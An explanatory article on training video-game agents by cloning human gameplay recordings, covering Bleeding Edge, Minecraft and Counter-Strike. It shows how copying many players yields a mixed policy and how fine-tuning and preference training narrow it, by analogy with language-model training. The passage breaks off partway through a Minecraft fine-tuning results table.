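# Human gameplay data as a mixture of behaviours, and how fine-tuning and preferences select one

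## Training a game agent on human recordings, and the comparison with web text

A game agent is a program that plays a video game, often through the same screen and controls that a person would use. One way to build an agent is to record people playing and train a neural network to do what they did. Researchers call this imitation learning, and its advantage is that nobody has to define good play. But people play differently. Some are experts and others are beginners, they take different routes, and a few try to spoil the match for everyone else. An agent that has learned to copy thousands of them only sometimes does what its designer wants.

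In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research trained an agent on more than a year's worth of recorded human play from Bleeding Edge, an Xbox team combat game. They then tested it at the start of a match, where three launch ramps lead off the starting island. The agent reached a ramp in 56% of runs, and which ramp it reached varied, as it had among the human players. A designer who wanted it to take the left ramp every time could not have relied on it to do so. More data would not obviously help. The paper's accompanying web page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, points out that a larger model trained on more recordings may learn more about the game but still has no way to distinguish expert play from novice play.

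This matters to studios because they might want agents as allies, opponents, background characters or automatic testers, and each role requires different behaviour. One alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens those that score well, but someone has to write the reward, and a playing style is hard to put into a formula. Another is to imitate only clean examples of the wanted behaviour, but a studio may not have enough of them. The remaining option is to train on the mixed recordings first and narrow the agent's behaviour afterwards. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already do something similar with web text, and Jelley and colleagues set out to apply their procedure to game agents.

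### Behavioural cloning

The raw material is the play log: a recording of a person's game, with what was on screen and, where available, the buttons pressed. Training turns a pile of play logs into a policy, which is the function that gives the probability of each action from recent observations. Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to get there. It trains the policy to predict the action a person took, given what they had seen so far. Jelley and colleagues, who cite Dean Pomerleau's 1991 work on autonomous navigation for the method, write its loss (the number that training pushes down) like this:

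L(π) = E_D [ −log π(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …) ]

Here oₜ is the picture on screen at time t, aₜ is the player's action at that time, and π(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …) is the probability the policy assigns to that action given the current and earlier pictures. E_D is the average over the dataset D. The minus sign and the logarithm make the loss small when the policy assigns the player's action a high probability, and large when it assigns a low one. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss.

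The formula has no term for who won the match or how skilled the player was. If a beginner walked into a wall, that is the correct action to predict at that moment, and the formula penalizes the policy for failing to predict it, just as it would for failing to predict an expert's dodge.

In the Bleeding Edge experiment, an action is the state of the whole gamepad at one step, with ten steps a second. The gamepad has 12 buttons and two joysticks, and each joystick is split into a horizontal and a vertical axis with 11 possible positions each. The policy therefore makes 16 predictions at every step, and the loss covers all of them.

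After training, the policy plays without a recording to follow. At each step, it takes in the current frame, computes probabilities over actions and samples one, and the game produces the next frame. One run of play from start to end is a trajectory, and a trajectory that the agent produces is a rollout. Because the agent samples its actions, two rollouts from the same point can end in different places.

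### How developers train a language model

Language-model training starts in much the same way. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Microsoft AI (2026), in a report on its model MAI-Thinking-1, notes that the early phases of training give the model "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but leave its conduct unspecified. Given a question, a model at this stage may answer it or may continue with more questions, because lists of questions also appear on the web.

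In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the same loss but replaces the web text with a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good replies.

The last stage is preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and human labellers say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any reply. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

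*Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (2024), a position paper, calls it "straightforward" to regard fine-tuning as behavioural cloning and RLHF as reinforcement learning. On that reading, developers influence behaviour during pretraining and fine-tuning only by choosing what the model imitates. The model first receives information that one output is better than another during preference training.

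For games, Jelley and colleagues split the procedure into five steps, largely because an agent must play before anyone can compare its play. First, they train a base agent by cloning a large and varied set of play logs. Second, they fine-tune it by cloning a smaller set that suits the task. Third, they run the fine-tuned agent many times from the same kind of starting position and collect preferences between the resulting trajectories. Fourth, they train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they train the agent in the live game with reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its play.

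### The analogy, term by term

Jelley and colleagues drew the comparison in June 2024, and it runs through nearly every part of the process.

| Language model | Game agent |
|---|---|
| Web text by many writers | Play logs from many players |
| Next token | Next controller action |
| Prompt | Opening frames, plus any earlier play still in the agent's memory |
| Reply | Trajectory |
| Unhelpful or toxic reply | Novice or malicious play |
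| Chosen instructions and replies | Chosen recordings, or demonstrations by the designer |
| Labeller comparing two replies | Designer comparing two trajectories |
| Customer-service bot, search engine, coding assistant | Ally, opponent, background character, game tester |

The prompt is the loosest of these matches, since an opening frame shows the agent where it is standing but carries no request.

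The row on bad behaviour covers two faults. A novice lacks skill, as an unhelpful reply lacks substance. A malicious player may be skilled and use that skill to ruin the game, which is closer to a fluent insult. Cloning reproduces both because both are in the data. But a lot of unwanted play is competent and free of malice, just not the kind the designer wanted. The Bleeding Edge experiment examines this case.

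The worry about copying bad conduct predates the analogy. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project that trained agents on Minecraft videos from the internet, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) warned that this kind of pretraining could lead to "emulating inappropriate behavior" as it spread to other domains. They expected no direct harm from their own Minecraft models and did not test the concern experimentally. Jelley and colleagues later worked out the analogy stage by stage. By their account, they were the first to study the benefits of applying the full language-model training procedure to agents that go from pixels to a unified set of controls.

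Independent evidence also gives some reason to think that methods might carry over. Language models improve with size and data along fairly regular curves called power laws. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, found the same types of curve in world modelling, where a network learns to predict the environment instead of the player's next move. This suggests that pretraining on play is similar to pretraining on text, although world modelling is only a related task, and regular improvement in prediction does not by itself make behaviour easier to steer.

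### Minecraft: getting actions out of video

Most of the evidence on narrowing a cloned agent's behaviour comes from two testbeds. The older one uses videos of people playing Minecraft, an open-ended game of gathering, crafting and building. Behavioural cloning needs to know both what happened on screen and which keys the player pressed, but the videos don't record the keys, a problem researchers had to solve. Web text doesn't have this problem because the next token to predict is always in the text itself.

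Baker and colleagues got round this by paying contractors to play normally while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these labelled recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action taken at each moment in a stretch of video. This is easier than cloning because the network can use both earlier and later frames. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player almost certainly pressed the key that opens it. A cloning policy sees only the past, so it would have to predict that the player was about to open the menu. When the team trained both kinds of model on the same data, the inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient.

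It was also fairly accurate, getting 90.6% of keypresses right and accounting for 97% of the variation in mouse movement on contractor recordings held back from training. Because it made some errors, the Minecraft agents imitate a slightly inaccurate record of what the players did.

The team then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and collected about 270,000 hours of video. They kept about 70,000 hours that they called "clean", using a filter trained on 8,800 still images labelled by contractors. The filter removed video with a streamer's face or a channel logo over the picture, video from platforms other than a computer, and video from game modes other than "survival", in which players start with nothing and must gather or craft everything they need. None of these criteria concerned how well anybody played, so the clean video could include any amount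 of indecisive play.

The inverse dynamics model labelled all 70,000 hours, and the team trained a policy with half a billion parameters to imitate the labelled play, choosing mouse and keyboard actions 20 times a second. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The team estimated that recording labelled play on the same scale would have cost millions of dollars. Later tests suggested that as little as 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, might have been enough to train the labelling model.

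Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned this base agent on narrower sets of recordings, and after that with reinforcement learning, so their three phases correspond to those used to train a language model. The last phase differed in that its reward came from a hand-written list of items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, not from people comparing stretches of play.

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues later used the same basic approach to build NitroGen, with behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. They again extracted the players' actions automatically.

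### Bleeding Edge: three ways off an island

Bleeding Edge is a 2020 game in which two teams of four fight each other, and each player picks one of thirteen characters. The game's servers saved replay files so that players could watch their old matches. These files include every player's controller actions, so the researchers did not need an inverse dynamics model to infer them. Players had accepted the recording in the game's licence agreement, and the researchers removed the players' Xbox identifiers.

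In the June 2024 text, the dataset consists of 71,940 individual player trajectories from 8,788 matches. They total 9,875 hours, or a little over eight minutes each. Jelley and colleagues did not filter them by skill or by character. Their policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 103 million parameters. It takes in up to 32 recent images of the screen, each 128 pixels square, which cover about three seconds of play. Training took roughly one pass through the data and about four days on eight graphics processors, around a two-hundredth of the processor time used for the Minecraft base agent.

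The task is deliberately simple. On the Skygarden map, each team begins on its own launch island, where a player appears at one of four nearby points. To join the fight, the player must cross to one of three jumppads (the ramps described earlier), which throw the player onto different parts of the main island. A good crossing takes about ten seconds, well beyond the agent's three-second memory, so by the time the agent nears a jumppad, its starting point is no longer in memory.

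Human players use all three jumppads, partly because the best choice depends on where their opponents are. Each choice forms a mode (a group of similar trajectories), and the play logs are a weighted mixture of these modes. The researchers wanted an agent that would always go to one chosen jumppad.

The jumppad task suits this purpose because it is hard to learn without demonstrations, but success is easy to count. Pressing buttons at random never got the agent to a jumppad, and learning the route by reinforcement alone would probably require a specially shaped reward and information about the agent's position that human players do not get. However, the test is narrow. Taking the right-hand jumppad is neither bad play nor offensive behaviour, so the experiment tests picking one acceptable mode out of several and gives little evidence about removing abuse. It also covers only the first few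 seconds of a match. Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, analysed more than 100,000 Bleeding Edge games and needed a space of high-level tasks to describe the patterns they found in human play.

Jelley and colleagues generated the preferences with a fixed rule that favoured the chosen jumppad, so no designer judged the trajectories. The rule let them vary the number of comparisons without paying for anyone's time, and they list its use among the limitations.

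On 28 December 2025 the team posted a revised version that added Amos Storkey as an author and recast the work as a position paper. In the June 2024 abstract they described a study of whether the language-model procedure could make an agent keep to one mode. In the new abstract they argue more broadly that agents "should be trained like LLMs", and offer the game experiment as a proof of concept. That seems the better description, because the task is only a ten-second walk to a ramp.

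## How copying many players produces one mixed policy

The Bleeding Edge agent went to different jumppads on different runs because the people it copied had gone to different ones. Its behaviour should also vary wherever else players differ, whether in route, style or skill. Probability theory shows what a perfect clone of a mixed group would do, and real agents come close to this in some respects but fall well short in others.

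### The mixture formula

Suppose that recorded play comes in several types, such as novice and expert play, or runs to the left jumppad and runs to the right. Let wₖ be the share of trajectories that belong to type k, and let pₖ(τ) be the probability that play of type k produces the trajectory τ. The play logs as a whole then follow this distribution:

p(τ) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(τ)

The weights wₖ add up to 1. A type is a way of playing, and the same person can play in more than one way. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, studied 23 people who had each played Bleeding Edge at least three times with each of two characters. They sorted each person's play by whether it leaned towards fighting or running away, and 11 of the 23 changed group when they changed character.

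The recordings carry no label for k, and the cloning loss has no use for one. Let h be the recent history that the policy takes in, and let p(a | h) be the share of cases with that history in which the player went on to take action a. The average loss at h then splits into two parts:

−Σₐ p(a | h) log π(a | h) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

H(p) is the entropy of the players' choices, or how unpredictable they are at that point, and it does not depend on the policy. KL(p ‖ π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the players' frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy copies the whole mixture, with every type in proportion to its weight, and leaving out the novices would raise it.

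At any given moment, the best policy's next action follows this formula:

p(a | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) pₖ(a | h)

P(k | h) is the probability that play with history h belongs to type k. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the type's overall share multiplied by how likely that type was to produce the history. So the clone's policy is an average over player types, with weights that change as the game goes on. If the last few seconds look like expert play, the experts get more weight. Training pushes the network towards this calculation without anyone programming it in, because a closer approximation predicts the next action better.

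### Novices and experts: a worked example

Say that 70% of the players are novices and 30% are experts, and that a choice between actions A and B keeps coming up. Novices choose A with probability 0.8 each time, and experts with probability 0.1. At the first choice, the clone has no evidence about which type to follow, so it chooses A with this probability:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

The best prediction is a 0.59 probability of A, even though none of the players chooses A 59% of the time. It gives an average loss of about 0.68. Predicting as if everyone were a novice gives 0.79, and as if everyone were an expert, 1.40. If the network began by copying only the experts, further cloning on the same data would move its prediction to 0.59.

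Suppose the clone picks B. A novice does so with probability 0.2 and an expert with probability 0.9, so the weights become 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for novices and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for experts. The experts' share is 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 66%, and the probability of A at the next choice drops to about 34%. The table shows other cases.

| Earlier choices that the policy can still see | Experts' share | Probability of A next |
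|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 59% |
| One A | 5% | 76% |
| One B | 66% | 34% |
| Two Bs | 90% | 17% |
| One B, now outside the context window | 30% | 59% |

The clone's own actions become part of the history, so one early, partly random choice can shift a whole run towards expert play. But the policy takes in only a stretch of recent play, called the context window. Once the B has dropped out of that window, the figure returns to 59% if nothing on screen shows what the agent chose.

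If the choice comes up ten times, about 10% of the human players will pick B every time, nearly all of them experts. A clone that takes all its earlier choices into account will do the same in about 10% of its runs, but a clone that makes each choice independently will do so only about once in 7,500 runs. The second clone still picks A 59% of the time overall, as in the human data, but it behaves like a single, rather inconsistent player who averages 59%, instead of a mix of novices who average 80% and experts who average 10%.

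Bleeding Edge's base agent has a 32-step window, which covers about three seconds, so it may lose track of which jumppad it set out for during the ten-second run. The screen partly makes up for this, because halfway along the left-hand route the left jumppad is in front of the agent, and most people who got that far presumably kept going. But where the routes overlap, or the view would look the same whichever jumppad it was heading for, the agent could start towards one and drift towards another. Jelley and colleagues note that a longer window captures more of the state of the game but needs more computation. We won't know how many of the failed crossings a longer window would prevent until someone compares agents with different windows.

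Work on another game hints that memory matters. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained an agent to play the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive from screen images. A version that took in a stack of several recent frames did well when it only had to stand and aim, but it often got stuck in doors and corners when it had to find its way around a map. Adding a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from one frame to the next, largely fixed this. The final agent still quickly lost track of an enemy who had gone behind cover.

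### Averaged actions and mismatched controls

The formula assumes that the policy can express any set of probabilities, but some common designs can't. The simplest way to predict a mouse movement, for example, is to output a single number and penalize its squared distance from what the player did. The number that minimizes this penalty is the average of the players' movements. If half the players turn 30 degrees left to go round a pillar and the other half turn 30 degrees right, the clone goes straight into the pillar.

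Pearce and Zhu ran into this problem in their first experiments, where their agent, faced with two paths, steered for a point midway between them. They then divided mouse movement into bins, 19 horizontal and 13 vertical, and had the network give each bin a probability, so that left and right could both be likely without making the middle likely. The same problem occurs in robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that averaging two good grasps can produce one that does not work, and that predicting actions in chunks of several steps improves coordination over time but does not prevent averaging. Adding random variation around the predicted number does not help much either, because the variation still centres on the average, as Pearce, Rashid and colleagues point out in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023).

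The Bleeding Edge and Minecraft agents both use bins, so they avoid this fault. But a policy that uses bins can have another fault if it predicts each control separately. Baker and colleagues give an example in which, in the same situation, half the players press forward and attack, and the other half press left and drop an item. Each of the four keys is pressed half the time, so a policy that treats them separately gives each one a probability of 0.5. All 16 combinations of keys are then equally likely, although players used only two of them. The agent may press forward and drop its item, press all four keys, or press nothing.

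Baker and colleagues removed every frame without a keypress or mouse movement from the training data, but a policy that predicted each key separately still produced many empty actions. To fix this, they switched to a policy that chooses from a list of whole key combinations. A complete list, with 20 keys and the binned mouse movements, would have had more than 120 million entries. They cut it to fewer than 9,000 by dropping combinations that do nothing in the game, such as forward with back, and predicting the exact mouse movement in a second step. Agents with and without the new list gathered and crafted at fairly similar rates, so the empty actions may have done little harm in Minecraft.

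The Bleeding Edge policy still predicts the two axes of each joystick separately. If half the players push the stick fully left and the other half push it fully forward, the agent will go diagonally a quarter of the time and leave the stick centred another quarter. It chooses again a tenth of a second later. By then it may have moved far enough for one route to look more likely, so the result could be hesitation more than a lasting error. Pearce and Zhu also kept separate predictions and found that this worked well enough, though they could imagine cases where it would not. A player might step left and reload behind cover, or stand still and fire. An agent that mixes the two could stand in the open while it reloads.

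*Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, notes that robotics researchers and developers of driving systems have the same problem with bins. One alternative is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a complete action remains, so it produces all parts of the action together. Pearce and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, using 566 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. In each one, a person did four tasks, such as opening the microwave or turning on a burner, in one of 25 orders.

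With the same type of network, the diffusion agent completed four tasks in 77% of runs, the agent trained on squared error in 69%, and the agent with separate bins in 34%. People completed four tasks in 98% of the demonstrations. The squared-error agent, which averages actions, did better than the agent with bins, the reverse of what Pearce and Zhu found with the mouse. The arm has nine movements to coordinate at once, and choosing each one separately seems to have hurt performance more than averaging did.

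The clone's behaviour also depends on the rule for picking an action. In the worked example, a clone that always takes the most probable action will choose A every time. It never plays B, which would have raised the experts' share, and it exaggerates the novices' preference for A, which they choose only 80% of the time. Pearce and Zhu used this rule for walking and aiming because sampling made the movement jerky. They had to keep sampling for jumping, firing and reloading because these actions rarely have a probability above one half, so the clone would otherwise almost never have taken them.

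In the kitchen experiments, Pearce and colleagues had the agent draw several possible actions and choose the most likely one. It completed more tasks but concentrated on fewer of the orders in which people had done them. They also tried guidance, a method from image generation that makes a network's output depend more strongly on its input. At the strongest setting, the agent started with the bottom burner in 25% of runs, compared with 7% without guidance and 10% for people, and the share of runs in which it completed four tasks fell from 63% to 8%. Changing how an agent samples actions can therefore shift the mixture without new training, though not always in a useful direction.

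### How closely trained agents match the people

The kitchen also gives the clearest count of modes. People began with the microwave in 58% of demonstrations, the kettle in 32% and the bottom burner in 10%. Without guidance, the diffusion agent's figures were 62%, 30% and 7%. These are close, as the formula predicts, but the unguided agent then completed four tasks in only 63% of runs, against 98% for people.

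Bleeding Edge shows much the same pattern. Jelley and colleagues ran the base agent 1,000 times as the character Ninja, starting each run at random from one of four points. The agent favoured the middle jumppad, as people do, and reached all three in proportions the researchers describe as similar to those of human players. Some of its routes were direct and others roundabout. Yet 44% of the runs ended without reaching any jumppad. Some people also dawdle on the island, and a clone should copy them. We would need to know how often people fail to leave the island in the same time to work out how much of the 44% is copied dawdling.

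Pearce and Zhu recorded 95 hours of human Counter-Strike play by joining public servers as a spectator, and trained an agent to copy it. To compare where the agent and people spent their time, they divided the map into a 60-by-60 grid, let the agent play for 100 minutes and measured the earth mover's distance between its distribution and the human one. This is roughly how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other, so lower is closer. The agent scored 0.447, closer to human play than the game's built-in bot at 0.624, but still not very close. Some gap was likely anyway, because the recordings came from matches between people and the agent was tested against the game's bots.

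That agent also departed from the formula, apparently because of a limit of the network. Sniper rifles accounted for a fifth of the recorded play, and people using them move less and aim differently from people with an AK47. The weapon is usually visible on screen, so an ideal clone holding an AK47 would give the snipers almost no weight. But an agent trained on all the data played worse with the AK47 than one trained only on the 28% that was AK47 play. Styles can interfere with each other in a network even when the picture is enough to tell them apart.

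Matching people over several seconds is also harder than matching them at a single moment. Pearce and colleagues measured this in a Counter-Strike aiming exercise, using recordings of one skilled player. Their best agent's distance from the player was 4.5 on single actions, 24.5 on one-second sequences and 44.4 on two-second sequences. Part of this increase must come from longer sequences having more that can differ, but the distance for samples from the human recordings stayed below 1 at every length. The researchers say their method learns the choice at one step and leaves the connections between steps unsolved. An agent trained this way could choose actions with the right probabilities at each moment and still fail to follow one plan through.

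In Minecraft, the gap between the base agent and people is much larger. Baker and colleagues had the agent play 2,500 one-hour games, each in a fresh world. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per game, while their contractors made 5.44 in an hour, about 29 times as many. A crafting table is an early item that takes a proficient player about 50 seconds to make. The agent got through the opening of the game far less often than the contractors did, although it had learned a wide range of behaviour from the videos. It swam, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, took items from village chests, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under its feet.

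The contractors are an imperfect comparison, however, because they were not the people in the videos. Many of the team's search phrases were aimed at beginners, and could return videos by novices as well as by experts teaching them. Much of the footage also shows worlds where the player already has a crafting table and has no reason to make another. When the team later selected the opening minutes of videos whose descriptions suggested a new world, they got about 3,000 hours out of 70,000. During training, the network's predictions kept improving on held-out web video but began to get worse on the contractors' recordings after seven passes through the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may play differently, or that their recordings may look different. The 29-fold gap therefore includes both differences between the two groups of people and the clone's own errors, and it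 is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributes.

### The task-sets study of Bleeding Edge

In a February 2024 study, Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether a clone keeps the variety of the human players it copies. They used Power Collection, a mode of Bleeding Edge in which two teams score by gathering power cells and carrying them to platforms. They compared players by high-level tasks, which they call task-sets, instead of by button presses.

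A task-set has two conditions written in code. One defines when the task is open to a player, and the other defines when the player has done it. In one pair of tasks, the nearest enemy is within 2,100 distance units and has more than half its health, and the player is moving towards it. The player completes the fight task by dealing damage, and the flight task by moving away while the enemy is still within 3,500 units. Whenever both were open at once, the team calculated how likely the player was to complete each of them x steps later:

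P(done at t + x | both open at t) = (times done x steps later) ÷ (times both were open)

Plotting this against x gives one curve per task. The team took nine measurements from each pair of curves, including the area under each curve and the ratio between the two areas. Four pairs gave 36 numbers per player. The team then plotted each player as a point using UMAP, a method for turning many measurements into a flat map where similar cases lie close together.

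The human data came from 123 people who had each played the character Daemon in at least three games, for a total of 637 games. The agent was a larger version of the jumppad agent, with 222 million parameters and a window of 128 frames, and the team had trained it to imitate about 7,900 hours of play. They ran 600 one-minute rollouts, each starting from a random situation in a real match, and counted each rollout as a separate player. The agent played Daemon in 116 of them.

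People ran away more than they fought, but some fought much more than others, a difference that was clear on the map. The agent very rarely completed a fight task, and nearly all its rollouts looked alike. The team also compared exploiting (heading for the nearest power cells or platform) with exploring (moving away from them). People mostly exploited, though some visibly more than others. The agent did both about equally, and its map showed no grouping by this behaviour.

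To assess teamwork, the researchers measured how much of the time a player with no teammate nearby carried on alone when they could have regrouped. They compared one character from each of the game's three classes.

| Character | People playing alone | Agent playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Daemon (damage) | 44% | 74% |
| ZeroCool (support) | 31% | 70% |
| Makutu (tank) | 35% | 70% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the agent did not mirror human variation and was not aligned with human players, but the comparison has a serious weakness. During the rollouts, nobody controlled the other seven characters. Each one kept repeating its player's last recorded action, so a teammate who had been walking forward kept walking forward. No teammate would come over to join the agent, which makes the teamwork figures the least reliable of the three. Enemies did not react either, so the agent's fights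 differed from anything it had trained on.

The sameness of the rollouts is harder to dismiss, because a single minute of play is a noisier sample than several whole games, and noise should have spread the agent's points out. Forgetting could produce it. At the recordings' rate of 60 frames a second, 128 frames would cover only about two seconds, and the forgetful clone in the worked example also plays every run in much the same way, although the people it copies fall into two distinct groups. But forgetting alone would leave the averages unchanged, and here they moved a long way towards less fighting and more wandering, so something else must also have gone wrong. Two possible causes are the unresponsive characters and incomplete training, since the agent had made less than one full pass through its data.

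### Copied failures and unfamiliar situations

An agent that walks into a wall may be copying novices who did the same, or it may have reached a situation that its recordings hardly cover, where its predictions are little better than guesses. Researchers call the second problem distribution shift, because the situations the agent meets when it plays differ from those in its training data. Recordings of better players would help with copied failures, but they might make distribution shift worse, because experts seldom get into trouble and so seldom show how to get out of it.

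Small errors can lead an agent far from the situations in its training data. A ten-second crossing in Bleeding Edge has about 100 steps. If the agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that takes it into unfamiliar situations, its chance of finishing the crossing without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The cloning loss would barely reflect this problem, because it is calculated on histories that people produced, while an agent in play acts on a history that includes its own mistakes.

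Jelley and colleagues attribute much of the base agent's 44% failure rate to two kinds of distribution shift between the recordings and the test. The recordings contain all thirteen characters, many with cosmetic changes, while the test used only the default Ninja. In the recordings, a short animation and often some earlier play also come before the run to the jumppad, but the agent started the test with an empty memory.

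Their best evidence comes from a later stage of the experiment, in which they trained the agent further on 300 recordings that all featured Ninja and ended at a jumppad. About 10% of runs still failed. None of the 300 recordings showed a failure that the agent could copy, so copying can hardly be the main reason. They also trained an agent on those 300 recordings alone. When this agent missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind it, it kept running into the wall. It had never seen that view, and moving forward was the most common action in its data.

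The Counter-Strike agent made mistakes of this sort too. Pearce and Zhu report that it moved badly in a part of the map that people rarely visit, and that about once every ten minutes it got into a position it couldn't recover from. It also copied harmless human habits, such as shooting at chickens and pausing in the middle of a turn, as if the mouse had reached the edge of its pad.

An agent can exaggerate a habit it copies. Minecraft players press nothing and don't move the mouse in 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting or away from the keyboard. Baker and colleagues found that early versions of their agent did nothing far more often, in many cases more than 95% of the time. The mixture formula may explain why. After a few still frames, the player is more likely to have left the keyboard, so the clone predicts more stillness, which adds more still frames to its history. The same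 feedback made the clone in the worked example settle into expert play. The team removed idle frames from the training data to address this problem.

### How little of this concerns skill

Most of these results are about which task, place or route an agent picks. The three jumppads do not differ in quality, and neither do the orders of tasks in the kitchen. Sharma and colleagues found no pattern when they coloured their maps by score, so the styles they measured seem to have had little to do with how well people played.

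The Counter-Strike agent comes nearest to a test of skill. Pearce and Zhu wrote their recording script to follow whichever player was currently doing best on the server, so the data leaned towards good players. They trained the strongest version of the agent only on AK47 play and reduced the number of sequences without a kill. In matches against people, it got 0.22 kills per death, compared with 0.27 for a person with little gaming experience, 0.64 for a casual gamer and 2.34 for a strong player. The comparison is rough because it included only one person at each level, but the agent performed about as well as a beginner despite copying mostly the leaders of public matches. Its weakness can't have come mainly from copying weak players. It more likely came from the agent's own errors, which matter a lot in a game where a slightly late or inaccurate shot loses the fight.

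None of these experiments sorted the recordings by skill and counted how often the agent played at each level, as Pearce and colleagues did with first tasks in the kitchen. *Physical AI* recommends judging policies by how well and how consistently they carry out each strategy, instead of by average error, and the same approach would work for skill. In the worked example with novices and experts, the count would show whether the agent plays like an expert throughout about 30% of rollouts or for part of every rollout.

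## Narrowing the behaviour by imitating selected recordings

A designer who dislikes part of what a cloned agent does can pick out recordings that are free of it and train the agent further on those. This is supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cloning loss but replaces the large dataset D with a smaller, chosen set T. The mixture formula still applies, so an ideal fine-tuned agent copies the mix of play in T. If the designer keeps a share sₖ of the recordings of type k, the new weights are:

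w′ₖ = wₖ sₖ / Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ

Fine-tuning selects a single behaviour only if all the chosen recordings show it. Keeping only runs to the left jumppad gives that route a weight of 1, while keeping equal numbers of runs to each of the three jumppads gives each route a weight of one third, and the agent will still use all three.

Recordings are easy to sort by jumppad, since anyone can see where a run ended, but harder to sort by skill. Suppose the designer in the earlier example, where 30% of players are experts, can see only whether a player chose A or B. Keeping the recordings that begin with B retains 41% of the data and raises the experts' share to 66%. Requiring B at the first two choices retains 27% and raises the share to 90%. Requiring B ten times in a row removes practically every novice, but it also removes about 90% of the data, including most of the experts' recordings. An agent cloned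 from the remaining recordings would pick B every time, although a typical expert does so only nine times in ten.

The chosen recordings also cover only some of the situations an agent can get into. In the others, its behaviour is whatever remains from the first round of training.

### Bleeding Edge after fine-tuning

Jelley and colleagues fine-tuned their base agent on the 300 successful Ninja recordings, 100 for each jumppad. The recordings last about ten seconds each, or roughly 50 minutes in total. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on four graphics processors.

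In the next test, the agent reached a jumppad in 89% of runs, up from 56%, and took more direct routes. The new set of recordings excluded both failures and the other twelve characters, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from leaving out players who dawdled and how much from training on the character used in the test.

The choice of route changed roughly as the formula predicts. The base agent had favoured the middle jumppad, but the fine-tuned agent divided its runs more evenly, like the recordings it had copied. It also lost some of the variety in how it reached each jumppad, which made later training harder. A designer who wanted the agent to use the left jumppad would have gained little, because it went there in only a little over 30% of runs.

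The researchers could have fine-tuned on the 100 left-hand recordings alone. They did not report trying this in the June 2024 paper, so it is unclear how reliably so few recordings would have kept the agent to one route.

### Whether the first round of training was necessary

To check whether 50 minutes of good play would be enough without the year of mixed play, Jelley and colleagues trained a new network on the 300 recordings alone. Fine-tuning had used 1,500 updates, but they gave the new network 20,000, by which point its loss seemed to have stopped falling.

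| Recordings used for training | Runs that reached a jumppad |
|---|---|
| All the mixed play | 56% |
| The 300 chosen recordings | About 80% |
| All the mixed play, then the 300 | 89% |

On this narrow test, training on 50 minutes of suitable play worked better than training on a year of mixed play. Using both worked better still, cutting the failure rate from about 20% to about 10%.

The network trained from scratch also used the jumppads unevenly, going left in fewer than 10% of runs although players did so in a third of its training recordings. The researchers call this result surprising. The mixture formula describes a policy that predicts as well as possible, and a network trained on only 100 examples of each route may be far from that. A small error near the start could send the agent towards the wrong jumppad. Choosing recordings in the right proportions therefore does not guarantee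 that the agent will take the routes in those proportions.

The two agents also seemed to differ in how they handled mistakes. After missing a jumppad, the agent trained from scratch kept running into the wall behind it, whereas some fine-tuned agents hit the wall, turned round and reached the jumppad. No recording in the chosen set shows anyone doing this, so the ability presumably came from the mixed play. Jelley and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal, and they do not report how often either agent recovered. If the ability did come from the mixed play, bad habits from that play could also survive in any situation that the chosen recordings leave out.

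Larger networks coped better with the small dataset. Versions with 4 million and 25 million parameters, trained on the same 300 recordings, both failed more often than the version with 103 million. There is some evidence from other games that broad initial training helps. *NitroGen* (Magne et al.) reports that its agent's task success rates on unseen games were up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained from scratch.

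### Two kinds of fine-tuning in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned their Minecraft base agent in two ways to improve its play in the first few minutes of a new world. For the first, they used the 3,000 hours of opening play they had picked out of its training videos.

For the second, they paid contractors about $8,000 to record some 420 hours of new play. Each contractor started in a new world and had ten minutes to build a basic house from wood, dirt and sand, with a hard stop at 20 minutes. Many began by making tools, commonly spending the first two minutes on a wooden pickaxe and then mining stone for better tools before they started on the house.

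The table shows how many times more of each item the fine-tuned agents gathered or made than the base agent.

| Item | After early-game videos | After house-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 | 7 |
| Planks | 6.1 | 59 |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 | 213 |
| All crafted items | 5.5 | 59 |

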